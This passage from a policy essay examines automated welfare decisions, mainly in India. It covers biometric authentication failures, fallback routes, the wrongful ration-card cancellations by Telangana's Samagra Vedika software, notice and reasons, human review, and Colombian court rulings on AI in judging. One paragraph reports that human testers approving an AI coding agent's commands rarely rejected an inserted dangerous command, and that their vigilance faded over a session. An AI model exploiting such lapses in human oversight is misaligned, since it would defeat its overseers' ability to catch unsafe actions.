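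The 2021 report also suggested that almost all refusals at the time might have been wrongful, meaning that nearly everyone refused was eligible. The 35% measures something else, the share of eligible people whom the agency refused. Both figures can be true. If an agency approves 90 eligible people and refuses 10 others, all of them eligible, it has excluded only 10% of eligible people, yet every refusal is wrong. A lawyer should ask for both rates, since an agency can quote whichever is more flattering.

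### Why failed appeals prove little

Agencies sometimes treat a low number of successful appeals as a sign that their decisions are sound. In the grant case, the organisations argued the opposite, that a 99% rejection rate on appeal showed the system was broken. Such figures can't show which side is right without information about how appeals work.

The share of appeals that succeed depends on how many of the people appealing were wrongly refused and on how often the tribunal corrects a wrong refusal. If one of 100 appeals succeeds, perhaps only one person was wrongly refused and the tribunal corrected the mistake, or perhaps 60 were and it corrected only one.

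In South Africa the second explanation is much more likely, because the tribunal could not accept new evidence. The government conceded this, and its concession supports the organisations' case better than the 99% figure, which also leaves out people who never appealed.

India's identity authority made the same mistake by relying on complaints to reveal wrongful refusals. By March 2018 it had rejected 69.1 million enrolment applications as duplicates. The petitioners suspected that some came from genuine people without an Aadhaar number. The authority answered that nobody rejected had complained or gone to court, so the genuine applicants must have enrolled again and the rest were fraudsters. It may be right about most of them, since many people applied twice when their cards were late. But a labourer whom the software confuses with someone else is unlikely to sue. When the lawyers asked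 how many field checks the authority had made on rejected applicants, it gave the number of rejections instead and said people could apply again.

### A minimum plan for measuring errors

Neither court required the agency to measure its errors by checking a sample of people in person. Such a check would cost little for a system that serves millions, and a judge faced with disputed facts could order one.

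The agency should start with two lists, one of people the software refused and one of people who were entitled but received nothing. The second list includes those who gave up or found the machine broken. Andhra Pradesh had the information for such a list in 2015, when it noticed that 22% of beneficiaries had not collected their grain. Where there is no list of entitled people, as with a grant that people must apply for, the agency needs a household survey.

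Someone independent of the agency should then visit a random sample and decide whether each person qualified on the day of the refusal. Suppose an agency approves 8 million people and refuses 5 million, and inspectors visit 400 of those refused and find that 240 qualified. That is 60%, with a margin of about five percentage points, so the agency has wrongly refused between 2.8 and 3.2 million people. If everyone it approved was eligible, it has excluded about 27% of eligible applicants. The margin depends almost entirely on the number of visits, so 400 visits would give a nearly equally precise percentage for an agency that refused 50 million.

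Some people will have moved or died. If inspectors find only 320 of the 400 and 192 of those qualified, the report should give the full range, from 48% if none of the missing people qualified to 68% if all of them did.

The agency should publish the results by district, age, disability, type of work and cause of failure. A sample of 400 is too small to divide this way, so each group of interest needs its own sample, starting with manual labourers and people over 70. The agency should also publish how many households had failures in several consecutive months, because a household that loses one ration needs a different remedy from one that loses twelve.

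Finally, before launch, the agency should set a limit on the rate of wrongful refusals, above which the software may no longer refuse anyone. Chandrachud wrote that no failure rate is acceptable in welfare, but taken literally that would close every system, including paper ones. A workable limit would be no higher than the error rate of the system being replaced, and lower where a mistake means hunger. The agency should compare the limit with the top of the margin of error, so that a small sample doesn't make the limit easier to meet. It should also apply the limit in each district, or good results in Gujarat will hide bad ones in Jharkhand. If a district exceeds the limit, its machines can keep recording sales, but the shops should give grain to every household on the list until someone finds the cause.

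## Another way to prove identity or apply

Any automated check will reject some people who are entitled to benefits, so the agency needs to give them another way to prove who they are, apply or be paid. Courts have been more willing to ask for this than to strike systems down. South Africa's High Court, for example, ordered the grants agency to accept applications at its offices as well as online. Indian judges have said since 2018 that nobody should lose a benefit because a scanner failed. The Indian government has been much slower to settle who may hand over food after a failed scan, and on what evidence.

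### What the Aadhaar majority said

In 2018, the majority in the Supreme Court of India accepted that fingerprints change with age, injury and illness, and that an iris scan can fail for a blind person. It recorded the Attorney General's statement that "no deserving person would be denied the benefit of a scheme" when authentication failed. It added that it "would be appropriate" for the regulations to let such people prove their identity by other means. It was firmer about children, saying that a child who cannot produce an Aadhaar number must still get the benefit on the basis of other documents.

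The government had argued that section 7 of the Aadhaar Act, which lets officials require Aadhaar for welfare, contains no rule that a failed match ends the entitlement, and that a person whose match failed could prove identity another way. The Attorney General cited a circular that the identity authority had issued on 24 October 2017. The judges said that this "takes care of the problem".

The statute offers less protection than that. Section 7 lets officials ask for authentication or for proof that the person has an Aadhaar number, so they may accept a card when a fingerprint fails, but they don't have to. It requires "alternate and viable means of identification" only for people who have no number yet. So a widow who enrolled years ago and whose fingerprints have since worn away has to rely on the circular, which the authority can withdraw, and on what the Attorney General told the court.

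The majority reasonably preferred repairing the scheme to ending it, since adding a fallback is far less disruptive than closing a system that hundreds of millions of people use. But it set no deadline and named no official who had to act. The India Forum's *Rights in the Aadhaar Machine* (2025) criticises the judges for taking assurances and circulars at face value. This criticism also matters for the proportionality ruling, because the majority treated wrongful refusals as a fault the government could repair. If the repair never reached the shops, a later challenger could ask the court to weigh the harm again.

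Mudliar's fieldwork in rural India suggests that in many places it did not. The procedure Mudliar describes has no step that lets the shopkeeper check a document instead when both the fingerprint and the phone code fail. We can't tell from this research how shops behave in every state, but the identity authority had no figures on refusals that would contradict it.

Accepting other identity documents at the ration shop also does not help families who have already been dropped from the ration list. The India Forum reports that Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old in Jharkhand, starved to death in 2017 after her family lost its ration entitlement through an Aadhaar-related failure.

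### Pragya Prasun's case

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to an ICICI Bank branch to open an account. Staff insisted that she blink for the camera, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*, but her injuries made that impossible. Banks use blinking as a "liveness" check, meant to show that the camera is filming a person and not a photograph.

Prasun and other survivors sued, and Amar Jain, a blind lawyer, brought a similar petition. They challenged how companies carry out "know your customer" (KYC) checks, the identity checks that Indian law requires of banks to prevent money laundering. Phone companies, insurers and pension funds make similar checks. The petitioners said people also need them to get scholarships, welfare payments and the yearly certificate that a pensioner is still alive.

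A customer applying online may have to take a selfie, fit their face inside a frame, read out a code that flashes on the screen or enter a one-time code within 30 seconds. A blind customer gets no guidance on where the camera is pointing. Jain also objected that a bank could reject the application if someone nearby prompted the customer, which may be a sign of fraud but is also how a sighted relative helps a blind customer.

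The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, replied that its rules did not require blinking and that bank staff could ask varied questions instead. If so, Prasun's bank had a lawful alternative when it turned her away, and either the staff did not know about it or their software prevented them from using it.

The Supreme Court of India ruled for the petitioners in *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others* on 30 April 2025. It relied partly on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act 2016, which requires reasonable accommodation, meaning adjustments that let a disabled person use a service on equal terms with others. It also relied on the constitutional rights to life and equality. The court reasoned that the right to life includes a right to digital access because people now reach welfare, health care and work through digital platforms. The government and regulators had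 said they were committed to accessibility, so this reasoning met little opposition.

The court issued twenty directions. The most important for a fallback are these:

- Regulators must tell companies to accept other proofs of liveness besides blinking, and a thumbprint in place of a signature.
- Companies must have certified professionals audit their systems for accessibility at intervals, and must include blind people in the final testing of every new app, website or feature.
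- The telecommunications department must keep a paper-based identity check available.
- The authorities must set up helplines that guide disabled people through the process by voice or video, and a way to complain.
- A designated human officer must have the power to override an automated rejection where an accessibility problem caused it.

The direction on testing could prevent the most trouble, because a blind tester would find the camera problem in minutes, before any customer met it. The direction requiring forms to capture the type and percentage of a customer's disability is less welcome, because it creates a sensitive record at every company. Recording the help customers need, such as "cannot blink" or "needs voice instructions", would serve the purpose while revealing less about them.

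The court also mentioned older people, the rural poor and linguistic minorities in its reasoning, but most of its directions concern disabled people. Simte (2025), in *Access Denied?*, notes that the judgment does not directly deal with labourers whose fingerprints have worn away or older people whose irises no longer scan. Both groups could use the court's argument about the right to life, but a labourer who doesn't count as disabled under the 2016 Act would lack the statute that made the petitioners' case so strong.

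### What has happened since

Regulators issued instructions fairly quickly. Within two weeks of the judgment, a letter from the Department of Telecommunications, *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025), told phone companies to comply and linked to the judgment, but did not explain how to comply. IndiaLaw's *Redefining KYC* reports that the securities regulator also issued directives.

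The central bank made more substantial changes. In August 2025 the Reserve Bank of India (2025) amended its rules so that a liveness check may not exclude a person with special needs. It also barred banks from rejecting any application "without application of mind" and required the officer to record the reasons. The rule on rejections protects everyone, including the labourer with worn fingertips. Taxscan reports that on the same day the Reserve Bank told lenders and payment companies to follow the court's directions.

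The same amendment allowed banks to use Aadhaar face authentication, which many blind people cannot complete alone, so Jain went back to court. On 16 November 2026 the judges warned the central government and the identity authority of contempt proceedings (Mohanty, 2026, *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication*). They demanded a detailed response and a fixed timetable for a version that blind and partially sighted people can use independently. They noted that people need Aadhaar authentication for rations, pensions and banking.

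Jain's argument shows why a helper is not a complete solution. A blind person who hands their phone to a stranger at a shop gives up privacy and perhaps their one-time codes. The dispute also exposes a problem with the government's advice to use face authentication when fingerprints fail, since a blind labourer may be unable to use either.

Examinations have produced a similar dispute. Bakshi (2026), in *NEET-UG*, reported in August that the court would hear a disabled candidate for the national medical entrance test who wanted another way to verify their identity. The Aadhaar majority had ruled in 2018 that examination bodies could not make Aadhaar compulsory, because an examination is not a welfare benefit.

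### A job lost to a failed scan

The Madhya Pradesh High Court took a simpler approach in a 2025 ruling described in Biometric Update's *Indian high court rules that biometric verification failure cannot deny legal rights*. The Life Insurance Corporation of India, a state-owned insurer, had refused Vinod Kumar Meena a job after he failed a biometric check during onboarding. Justice Subodh Abhyankar accepted that biometric checks help keep recruitment fair, but said that they can fail for reasons beyond anyone's control and that such a failure should not defeat a rightful claim. He ordered the corporation to verify Meena's identity from official documents, such as a passport or driving licence, and to issue the appointment letter within four weeks.

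Meena's right to the job depended on being the person who had passed the selection, and a failed scan is weak evidence that he was not. That reasoning applies equally to a ration card. But the ruling concerns employment, and courts outside Madhya Pradesh may treat it as only persuasive. Its timing would not suit welfare either, since a family that waits four weeks for grain has missed a month's ration.

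### Face scans for mothers' and children's food

India gives pregnant women, breastfeeding mothers and children aged six months to three years food to take home from anganwadis, which are local childcare and nutrition centres. The women's ministry began testing face recognition there in August 2024 and made it compulsory in July 2025, through circulars dated 5 March and 30 May. Face recognition had been optional before then, according to SFLC.in, a digital rights group. The Right to Food Campaign called the requirement exclusionary and unconstitutional and demanded its withdrawal, Counterview (2025) reports. The ministry says it wants to remove duplicate and invented recipients and stop food from leaking out of the programme.

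Each woman goes through an Aadhaar check with a one-time code, and the Poshan Tracker app compares her face with a stored photograph. BOOM describes an anganwadi worker with more than 18 years' experience asking a mother to pull her scarf over her head to match the earlier picture, although the worker had no doubt who she was.

BOOM also found references in the app to ML Kit, a free Google tool that detects faces. Google replied that the tool has no facial recognition capabilities and is not designed to identify individuals. The app could still use ML Kit to find a face in a picture and another program to compare it, but it is unclear which program makes the comparison and how often it is wrong.

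The official numbers improved rapidly, but they measure different things. *Automating Exclusion* (Kishwar and Goyal, 2026) reports that 76.9% of recipients had completed the identity check by August 2025. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, government data showed that nearly half of eligible people had not received rations through the system by the end of that year. By June 2026, the ministry reported that 97.87% of 43.7 million active recipients had completed the identity check and face matching, leaving 932,322 who had not.

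Two members of Parliament asked how many people had received their food late or not at all because of the checks. The ministry answered with the matching rate, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). The 932,322 may have received food by another route or gone hungry. The rate could also rise without service improving, if women who give up drop off the active list. It is also a national average, and rates differ widely between states: 99.94% in Karnataka, 90.91% in Kerala and 74.99% in Arunachal Pradesh.

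Karnataka's figure is hard to reconcile with what anganwadi workers told the state's High Court. Their union wants the court to quash the requirement and allow non-biometric distribution. James (2026), in *Karnataka High Court Seeks State's Stand On Anganwadi Workers' Plea*, reports that the union's lawyer said poor connections made the scheme almost 90% ineffective in rural areas. The court also heard that workers were receiving disciplinary notices for not using the face scan. The lawyer's figure is probably exaggerated, but the official rate may also overstate how well the service works, because workers threatened with discipline have good reason to get a match recorded by any means. On 23 April 2026 Justice Sachin Shankar Magadum asked the state to look into the matter and listed the case for 1 June. No court appears to have suspended the requirement.

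The ministry's app can match faces offline, a woman who can't travel can nominate someone to collect for her, and a helpline operates in 17 languages. But none of these lets a worker give food to a woman who comes in person and whose face the app rejects. The Aadhaar majority's ruling on children would be a good basis for challenging this gap. If a child without an Aadhaar number is entitled to benefits on other documents, it would be odd to refuse a child whose family has supplied the number because a photograph does not match. No court has yet decided that point.

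Kishwar and Goyal argue that face recognition should be optional, and that the government should create offline routes and legal remedies before it fully enforces the requirement. That order makes sense because the people who most need an offline route will need it from the first day of enforcement.

### Choosing a fallback that works

Each of the alternatives used in India solves a particular problem, and leaves some people out.

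| Fallback | What it solves | Who may still go without |
|---|---|---|
| Another family member's fingerprint | One person's worn fingertips | People who live alone; everyone during a network failure |
| One-time code by phone | A failed fingerprint | People with no phone or an outdated number |
| Face authentication | Worn fingertips | Many blind people; people whose looks have changed |
| Offline face matching | No connection | People whose face does not match |
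| A nominated collector | Illness or distance | People with nobody to send |
| Documents checked by staff | Any failure of the machine | People without papers; people whom staff refuse to help |

Only the document check works without a phone, a database or a camera, so it should always be available as the last resort. For a ration, the shopkeeper needs only some evidence that the customer belongs to a household on the list, such as the ration card and any document with a photograph. A person with no papers could bring a neighbour or local official to sign for them.

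The person at the counter should be able to approve the fallback. If approval has to come from a district office, the customer must make another journey and may lose another day's wages. The agency must also promise not to punish staff who use the fallback honestly. The disciplinary notices issued to the Karnataka workers give staff reason to fear punishment, and a cautious worker will turn people away.

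The decision should take minutes for food and perhaps a few days for a bank account. When the connection is down, staff can write the transaction in a register and enter it later. Poshan Tracker already lets workers record food distribution offline and upload it within five days, so the ministry could handle document checks the same way.

Staff and customers also have to know the fallback exists. A notice at the counter in the local language would help, and so would an on-screen message telling the worker what to do after a failed scan. An auditor can test this cheaply by choosing shops at random, sending in people whose fingerprints do not scan, and counting how many leave with their grain.

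### The worry about fraud

Governments fear that cheats will use any easier route, and for bank accounts this is a serious concern. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026) reports 21,928 complaints in eight months about criminals who pose as officials and frighten victims into paying, with losses above 6.47 billion rupees. The Supreme Court wanted banks to bear some of the losses, and asked to see new central bank identity rules, expected by 30 November, before they became final. A bank that may have to pay for fraud has a reason to reject customers whose identity is in doubt, including the disabled people whom the same court told it to accommodate.

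The proof required should therefore depend on how much an impostor could take. An impostor can move millions of rupees through a false bank account, but gets only a few kilos of grain from a false claim at a ration shop.

A failed scan is also poor evidence of fraud unless impostors are common. Suppose one customer in a thousand is an impostor and the scanner stops every one. At the 6% failure rate that the identity authority gave the Supreme Court, about 60 genuine customers would fail for every impostor caught. If 50 in a thousand were impostors, they would make up nearly half of the failures, and a careful document check would be worthwhile. Refusing everyone who failed would be wrong in either case.

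The greater danger in a ration shop is probably that the shopkeeper will record absent customers as failed scans and sell their grain. The agency can guard against this by phoning or visiting a random tenth of the households recorded as using the fallback. A shopkeeper who fakes 20 such records a month would then have an 88% chance of having at least one checked that month (1 − 0.9^20). One who fakes two a month would have only a 19% chance in a month, but 92% over a year. This works only if the households answer honestly and the inspectors do not take bribes. The agency should inspect any shop with an unusually high fallback rate, but never cap the number of people it may serve, because the cause may be a broken scanner.

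Even if all 932,322 unmatched recipients were false, feeding them would add only about 2.2% to the rations the women's ministry gives to those it has matched. An easy fallback might attract more false claimants, so the random checks have to start on the same day. Under the present rules, the ministry risks denying food to real mothers and children among the 932,322, and it has not told Parliament how many of them were fed.

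## Notice, reasons and a human decision before a benefit stops

A fallback at the counter helps a person whose fingerprint fails, but not a household whose ration card the state has already cancelled. That household needs to hear about the problem in time to respond, and someone with the power to change the decision has to consider the response. In Telangana, a southern Indian state of more than 30 million people, the government cancelled about 1.9 million ration cards without hearing the families first.

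### How Samagra Vedika judged a household

Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) gives the fullest account. Telangana issues food security cards to families that earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in towns, do not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and have no member with a regular job. Officials used to check eligibility by visiting homes and reading documents. In 2016 the state introduced Samagra Vedika, software that the Hyderabad police first used to profile people of interest. It searches up to 30 government databases and flags a family as ineligible if it finds, for example, a car registered to the husband.

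It is hard to tell whether a man in the vehicle register is the same man as in the benefit records, because the databases share no common ID number and clerks spell names differently. Amnesty International explained in 2024 how entity resolution software handles this. It cleans the records and discards pairs that clearly don't match. It then scores how likely each remaining pair is to describe one person, using details such as name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, and groups the records whose scores pass a threshold. A low threshold wrongly links poor families to strangers' property, while a high one misses some families that do own a car. Amnesty argued that a government that has to show savings will be tempted to set it low. That is plausible, but nobody outside the project knows the threshold, and Amnesty spent a year trying to test the software without getting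 access to it.

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her card in 2016. She applied again, but in 2021 officials refused her, saying her husband owned a car. Her husband, Syed Ali, had pulled a rickshaw, and the software had matched him with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali.

The rules still required physical checks, and officials could override the software's result by giving reasons and evidence, but accepting it took no work. Officials in several states told The Reporters' Collective, the newsroom behind the investigation, that they reject anyone the software identifies as well-off, because people hide their wealth. Bee said that nobody came to her house. A charity helped her trace the car to its real owner. Officials then admitted the mistake but refused her again, saying her family earned too much.

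Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, defended the software by pointing out that the old home visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. A vehicle register can indeed reveal a car that a bribed inspector would ignore. But that only justifies using the software to decide which families to ask, not cancelling a card before asking.

### The order to check every card

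S.Q. Masood, an activist who works with excluded families, challenged the cancellations in the Telangana High Court, which dismissed the case in March 2021 because the Covid lockdown had ended. Masood appealed, and on 27 April 2022, in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana* (2022), two judges of the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to verify in the field every card it had cancelled under a 2016 central government directive and to consider cardholders' objections without undue delay. The state's chief secretary also had to file a sworn statement describing any field checks officials had made before the cancellations. According to Deccan Herald, the judges heard that the state had applied 17 criteria.

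The judges made their best-known remark, that the state cannot cancel before it verifies, at the hearing, which Chowdhury (2022) reported in *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification*. The order contains no such rule. It didn't declare the cancellations unlawful or give families their cards back during the checks, so people whom the state had wrongly cut off years earlier had to keep waiting without grain.

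The latest published figures on the recheck run to July 2022.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 1.9 million cancelled cards |
|---|---|---|
| Applications for verification | 491,899 | 26% |
| Applications processed | 205,734 | 11% |
| Applications approved | 15,471 | 0.8% |

The judges had told the state to check every card, but these figures count only applications, which suggests that officials waited for families to come forward. Officials approved 7.5% of the applications they processed. Applied to all 1.9 million cards, that rate would mean about 143,000 wrongful cancellations, but this estimate is unreliable. Families who applied were probably more likely to qualify than those who didn't, which would make it too high. But officials could admit an error and still refuse, as they did with Bee, which would make it too low. Some cancellations may also have had nothing to do with the software.

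In the northern state of Haryana, a different system called Family ID removed people from the pension rolls. The chief minister admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners removed, about 70%, were eligible.

In *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (South First, 2024), Ranjan said that Samagra Vedika filtered out up to 95% of false applications and that the investigation had found only one genuine applicant who was excluded. By then the state had approved 15,471 applications on recheck. If the 95% is the share of false applications caught, it also does not measure how many genuine applicants were rejected, because a program that rejected everyone would catch 100% of false applications.

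The case was still before the Supreme Court in January 2024. Meanwhile, Maher Bee had won in the Telangana High Court in November 2023. Officials had refused her family a card because of a car, although her husband is paralysed in one leg and can't drive. The court found her eligible, but only for a card when the state next issued them. South First's *No bribes, no brokers* (2025) reports that the chief minister launched the distribution of more than 560,000 new cards in July 2025. Deccan Chronicle describes ward-level scrutiny and field surveys before approval, so officials seem to have gone back to visiting homes. It's unclear how many of the new cards went to families who had lost one.

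### Where the duty to give reasons comes from

The Telangana order doesn't identify the legal duty the state had broken. India has no general statute on administrative procedure, so the duty comes mainly from judges' reading of the constitution. Kenya and South Africa have set it out in statutes.

| Country | Source | What an affected person can expect |
|---|---|---|
| India | Articles 14 and 21 of the constitution, and court rulings | A fair procedure, normally with notice and a hearing; reasons from bodies that decide on people's rights |
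| Kenya | Article 47 of the constitution; Fair Administrative Action Act 2015 | Notice before the decision, a chance to respond, the evidence relied on, and written reasons |
| South Africa | Section 33 of the constitution; Promotion of Administrative Justice Act 2000 | Notice before the decision, a chance to respond, and written reasons on request |

In *Maneka Gandhi v Union of India* (1978), where the government had impounded a passport without giving reasons, the Indian Supreme Court held that a procedure affecting personal liberty must be fair, and that this normally includes a hearing. In *Mohinder Singh Gill* (1978), it held that judges must assess an official order by the reasons stated in it, and that officials can't add new ones once the case reaches court. This rule wouldn't have directly stopped Bee's officials, who changed their reason before any judge was involved. But if officials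 refuse a benefit because of a car, they can't defend that refusal in court by citing income.

Under the Kenyan and South African statutes, if an official fails to give reasons when the law requires them, a court presumes that there was no good reason unless the official proves otherwise. An agency that knows only that the software refused someone will struggle to prove that it had a good reason. Both statutes allow reasonable exceptions, as Indian judges do for emergencies, but a routine review of a ration list isn't an emergency.

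A more recent Indian ruling, *Rohit Bandu Nikalje versus The Regional Officer, UIDAI*, which the Bombay High Court decided on 6 May 2026, deals directly with a software mismatch. The petitioners were 19-year-old twin brothers who had enrolled in Aadhaar as children. When they tried to update their biometrics in 2022, the identity authority found a mismatch. Their lawyer suggested that someone might have swapped the brothers' data. Officials first told them to cancel their numbers and enrol again, then said a new circular had ended that option, then promised a correction, and finally said the numbers were suspended or cancelled. By then, the brothers' college admissions were at risk.

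The judges didn't order the authority to restore the old numbers, because they accepted that it has to keep false records out of the database. They told the brothers to enrol again and gave the authority four weeks to decide, requiring a written order with reasons if it refused. They then added directions for everyone in this position, based on the fairness that Article 21 requires. The authority must tell each person, in writing or electronically, the exact status of their record and the legal way to correct it. It must "endeavour" to run a help mechanism at its offices, and should preferably decide within four weeks.

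These directions would have spared the twins most of their repeated visits, but only the twins got an explicit right to written reasons. The authority could still comply by telling the next person "biometric mismatch, please enrol again", without saying what failed to match. The words "endeavour" and "preferably" also make it hard to hold the authority to the help mechanism or the deadline.

### Two notices

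Suppose the software has matched a woman's husband with a car owner who has a similar name. This invented notice would fail:

> Your household is ineligible as per system verification. This office has cancelled your food security card. For queries, contact the Civil Supplies Department.

The woman can't correct anything, because the notice doesn't mention the car. It also gives no rule, no deadline and no name, and the card has already gone. A better notice would read like this:

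> **Notice of 4 January 2027 about the food security card ending 4471**
>
> We are considering cancelling this card. You can keep collecting your ration until we decide and, if you appeal, until the appeal ends. On 14 December 2026 the transport department's register listed a car with a number ending 2208 under the name Ramesh Kumar Rao. A computer program matched this person with your husband, Ramesh Kumar, because the names are similar. Under the state's food security rules, a family that owns a four-wheeler cannot hold this card. If the car is not yours, tell us by 5 February 2027 at your ration shop, by phone or at the office below. Someone else can do this for you. You do not need to bring documents or find the car's owner. If we do not hear from you, an official will visit you before we decide. The assistant supply officer named below will decide by 26 February 2027 and write to you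 with reasons. You can appeal to the district grievance officer within 30 days of that letter.

The second notice identifies the fact, its source and its date, so the woman can see that the car belongs to someone else. It gives only part of the registration number and no address, to protect the other man's privacy. It also leaves the checking to the office, which can look up the car in minutes, whereas Bee needed a charity's help. If the office later decides that the family earns too much, it should send a new notice and allow time for another reply.

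None of the three countries' general laws expressly requires a benefit to continue during an appeal. The argument for continuing it is that wrongly stopping a benefit can cost far more than wrongly paying it for a little longer. Bee's household could buy up to 12 kilos of rice a month at one rupee a kilo instead of about 40, saving 468 rupees a month. Two extra months of rations for a family later found ineligible would cost about 940 rupees. Seven years without the ration cost Bee's household around 39,000 rupees at the same prices, if it bought the same amount of rice.

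A monthly cash grant leaves less time, so the agency could make the payment in doubt, ask its question, and stop the next payment if the answer confirms the problem. A first-time applicant has no payment to continue, so a quick decision matters more. In every case, whoever hears the answer must be able to act on it. South Africa's grant tribunal, for example, could not accept new evidence, so even an excellent notice would have achieved little.

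Delivering the notice needs as much care as wording it. Many Indian families have changed their phone number since they enrolled, as Mudliar found, and some can't read, so a text message alone would miss them. The ration shop is a better place to deliver it, because the household goes there every month. The shopkeeper could hand over the notice in the family's language and read it aloud, and the office could visit any family that does not appear. A shopkeeper who steals grain might not want families to know their rights, so the office should also phone or visit a sample of families to check that notices arrive.

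### What a judge may hand to ChatGPT

A notice that names an official is of little use if the official merely repeats the software's answer. The most detailed ruling on what a human must decide personally is the Colombian Constitutional Court's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, which concerns a judge.

A mother in Cartagena, whom the court calls Blanca, asked her autistic son's health insurer to waive his fees and pay for transport to his therapy. She won in the first court. In January 2023 a second judge upheld the ruling, then asked ChatGPT 3.5 questions about the case and copied its answers into the judgment. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case to determine whether the judge or the software had decided it.

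The court concluded that the judgment was valid because the judge had already identified the rules, applied the precedent and reached a result before consulting ChatGPT. But the judge had only partly explained their use of the tool, and some of the information ChatGPT supplied was imprecise. The court used the case to set out a division of work for the whole judiciary.

| AI may help to | The judge must personally |
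|---|---|
| Assign and schedule cases, and sort files | Interpret the facts |
| Find earlier rulings and compile statistics | Weigh the evidence |
| Answer routine questions from the public | Give the reasons |
| Correct and summarise text that a person then checks | Make the decision |

For tools such as ChatGPT that are not built for Colombian law, the court also distinguished between questions about facts and questions about the outcome. A judge may ask what autism is or where to find the case law, but must check the answer and disclose the use, and may not ask how to resolve the case. Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), the body that administers Colombia's courts, explains in its official summary that a ruling made by AI without a judge's own assessment is invalid. The court required the judiciary's guidelines to provide for an identifiable person who can answer concerns and evaluate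 what the AI did. Binding guidelines followed in December 2024, and the Blavatnik School of Government reports that they require courts to verify AI output, disclose its use and keep a detailed record.

The ruling is weak because it relies on the order of events. The evidence that the judge decided first was the judge's own statement and the order of the paragraphs in the judgment. A judge could ask ChatGPT first and still write the judgment in the approved order. The record that the guidelines now require should make that harder to hide, if it shows when the judge consulted the tool.

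The ruling doesn't bind welfare agencies, and an agency may lawfully automate more than a court can, because the constitution gives judges the role of deciding cases personally. If the ruling's reasoning were applied to welfare by analogy, software could find a car in a register and measure how similar two names are, but an official would decide whether the car belongs to the family. In Telangana, the software in effect made that decision too.

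### How often reviewers catch the mistake

Some legal protections also depend on whether a human took part in the decision. Kenya's Data Protection Act lets a person ask for reconsideration of a decision based "solely" on automated processing. South Africa's data protection statute restricts certain decisions based solely on automated profiles. India's 2023 data protection law has no comparable right. An agency could try to avoid the Kenyan and South African rules by having an official approve each result with a click.

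*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that supports decisions on benefits. Avola's entry in a public register of algorithms emphasises that caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may feel they have to accept a result that looks objective. It presents this as a possible risk, not a measured effect.

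Studies differ widely on how often people follow automated advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials and cadets at the US military academy did so in 3.9%. The review *Man and machine* (2026) covers a trial in which judges followed a risk score's recommendations 70% of the time, and other studies in which people often overrode the software.

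Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much less encouraging result from computer programming, in a test where 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an AI's commands one by one. When the company swapped in an obviously dangerous command, only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these approvals with its own automatic check, and approving code is not the same as deciding on someone's food benefit. But the decline over a session should worry any office where a clerk works through hundreds of similar files.

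Effort seems to explain part of the variation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected an AI's wrong suggestions less often when doing so took extra work. Telangana's rule created the same problem by requiring officials to produce reasons and evidence only when they disagreed with the system. Reviewers also can't be relied on to notice bias. The European Commission tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany and found them as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

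There is also good evidence that human review can help. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in which child protection workers decided whom to investigate. Workers who saw an algorithm's predictions did not follow them mechanically, and fewer children went to hospital because of maltreatment. The paper estimates that workers and algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone. However, a decision to investigate is easier to reverse than a decision to stop a benefit.

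A useful test of human review is the share of the software's mistakes that reviewers catch. How often they agree with the software is a poor test by itself, because if the software is right 97% of the time, careful and careless reviewers alike will agree with it about 97% of the time. Suppose 75 of every 1,000 proposed cancellations are wrong, close to the approval rate in Telangana's recheck. Reviewers who caught only 13.6% of those mistakes would preserve benefits for about 10 families and wrongly cut off the other 65.

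### Making the review real

An agency that wants its officials to decide, and wants to be able to prove it in court, could organise the work as follows:

- The official sees the vehicle record and the family's details side by side, and writes down whether they describe the same person before seeing the software's score.
- Keeping a card and cancelling it require the same short written reason, so that neither is the easy choice.
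- The official can keep the card in force without a manager's permission, and the office doesn't set targets for cancellations.
- The official's name is on the notice and the final letter, and the file shows what they looked at and for how long.
- Each official handles a limited number of files a day, since attention appears to fade with repetition.
- The agency regularly mixes in files with mistakes it already knows about, and stops cancelling cards if officials miss too many.

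For the last check, 200 planted files would be enough. If officials caught 90% of the mistakes, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The agency would have to reverse any wrong decision on a planted file before it reached a real family.

The obvious objection to human review is the staff time it would take. At ten minutes a file, reviewing 1.9 million cancellations would take about 317,000 hours, or roughly 200 people working for a year. But Telangana made its cancellations over several years, and the software could still do the searching. Home visits take much longer, so officials could keep them for families who dispute the record or don't reply. A family that does own the car on its record will often have no reason to dispute it, and the office can then close the file without a visit.

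## Disclosure of how a system works

A good notice lets a family correct a mistake in its own case, but it can't show whether the software is making the same mistake with thousands of other families. Somebody outside the agency has to inspect the system to find that out. That person need not have lost a benefit, so a claim to inspect it usually rests on the public's right to information and not on the right to a fair hearing.

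In *Sentencia T-067/25* (2025), Colombia's Constitutional Court ordered the health ministry to hand over the source code of a pandemic app. Source code is the text programmers write, which a computer translates into instructions it can run.

### The request for CoronApp's code

Colombia's government used CoronApp to track the spread of Covid-19. People reported their symptoms, and the app recorded their phones' locations and used Bluetooth to work out who had been near an infected person. By early 2021 at least 13 million people had entered personal data.

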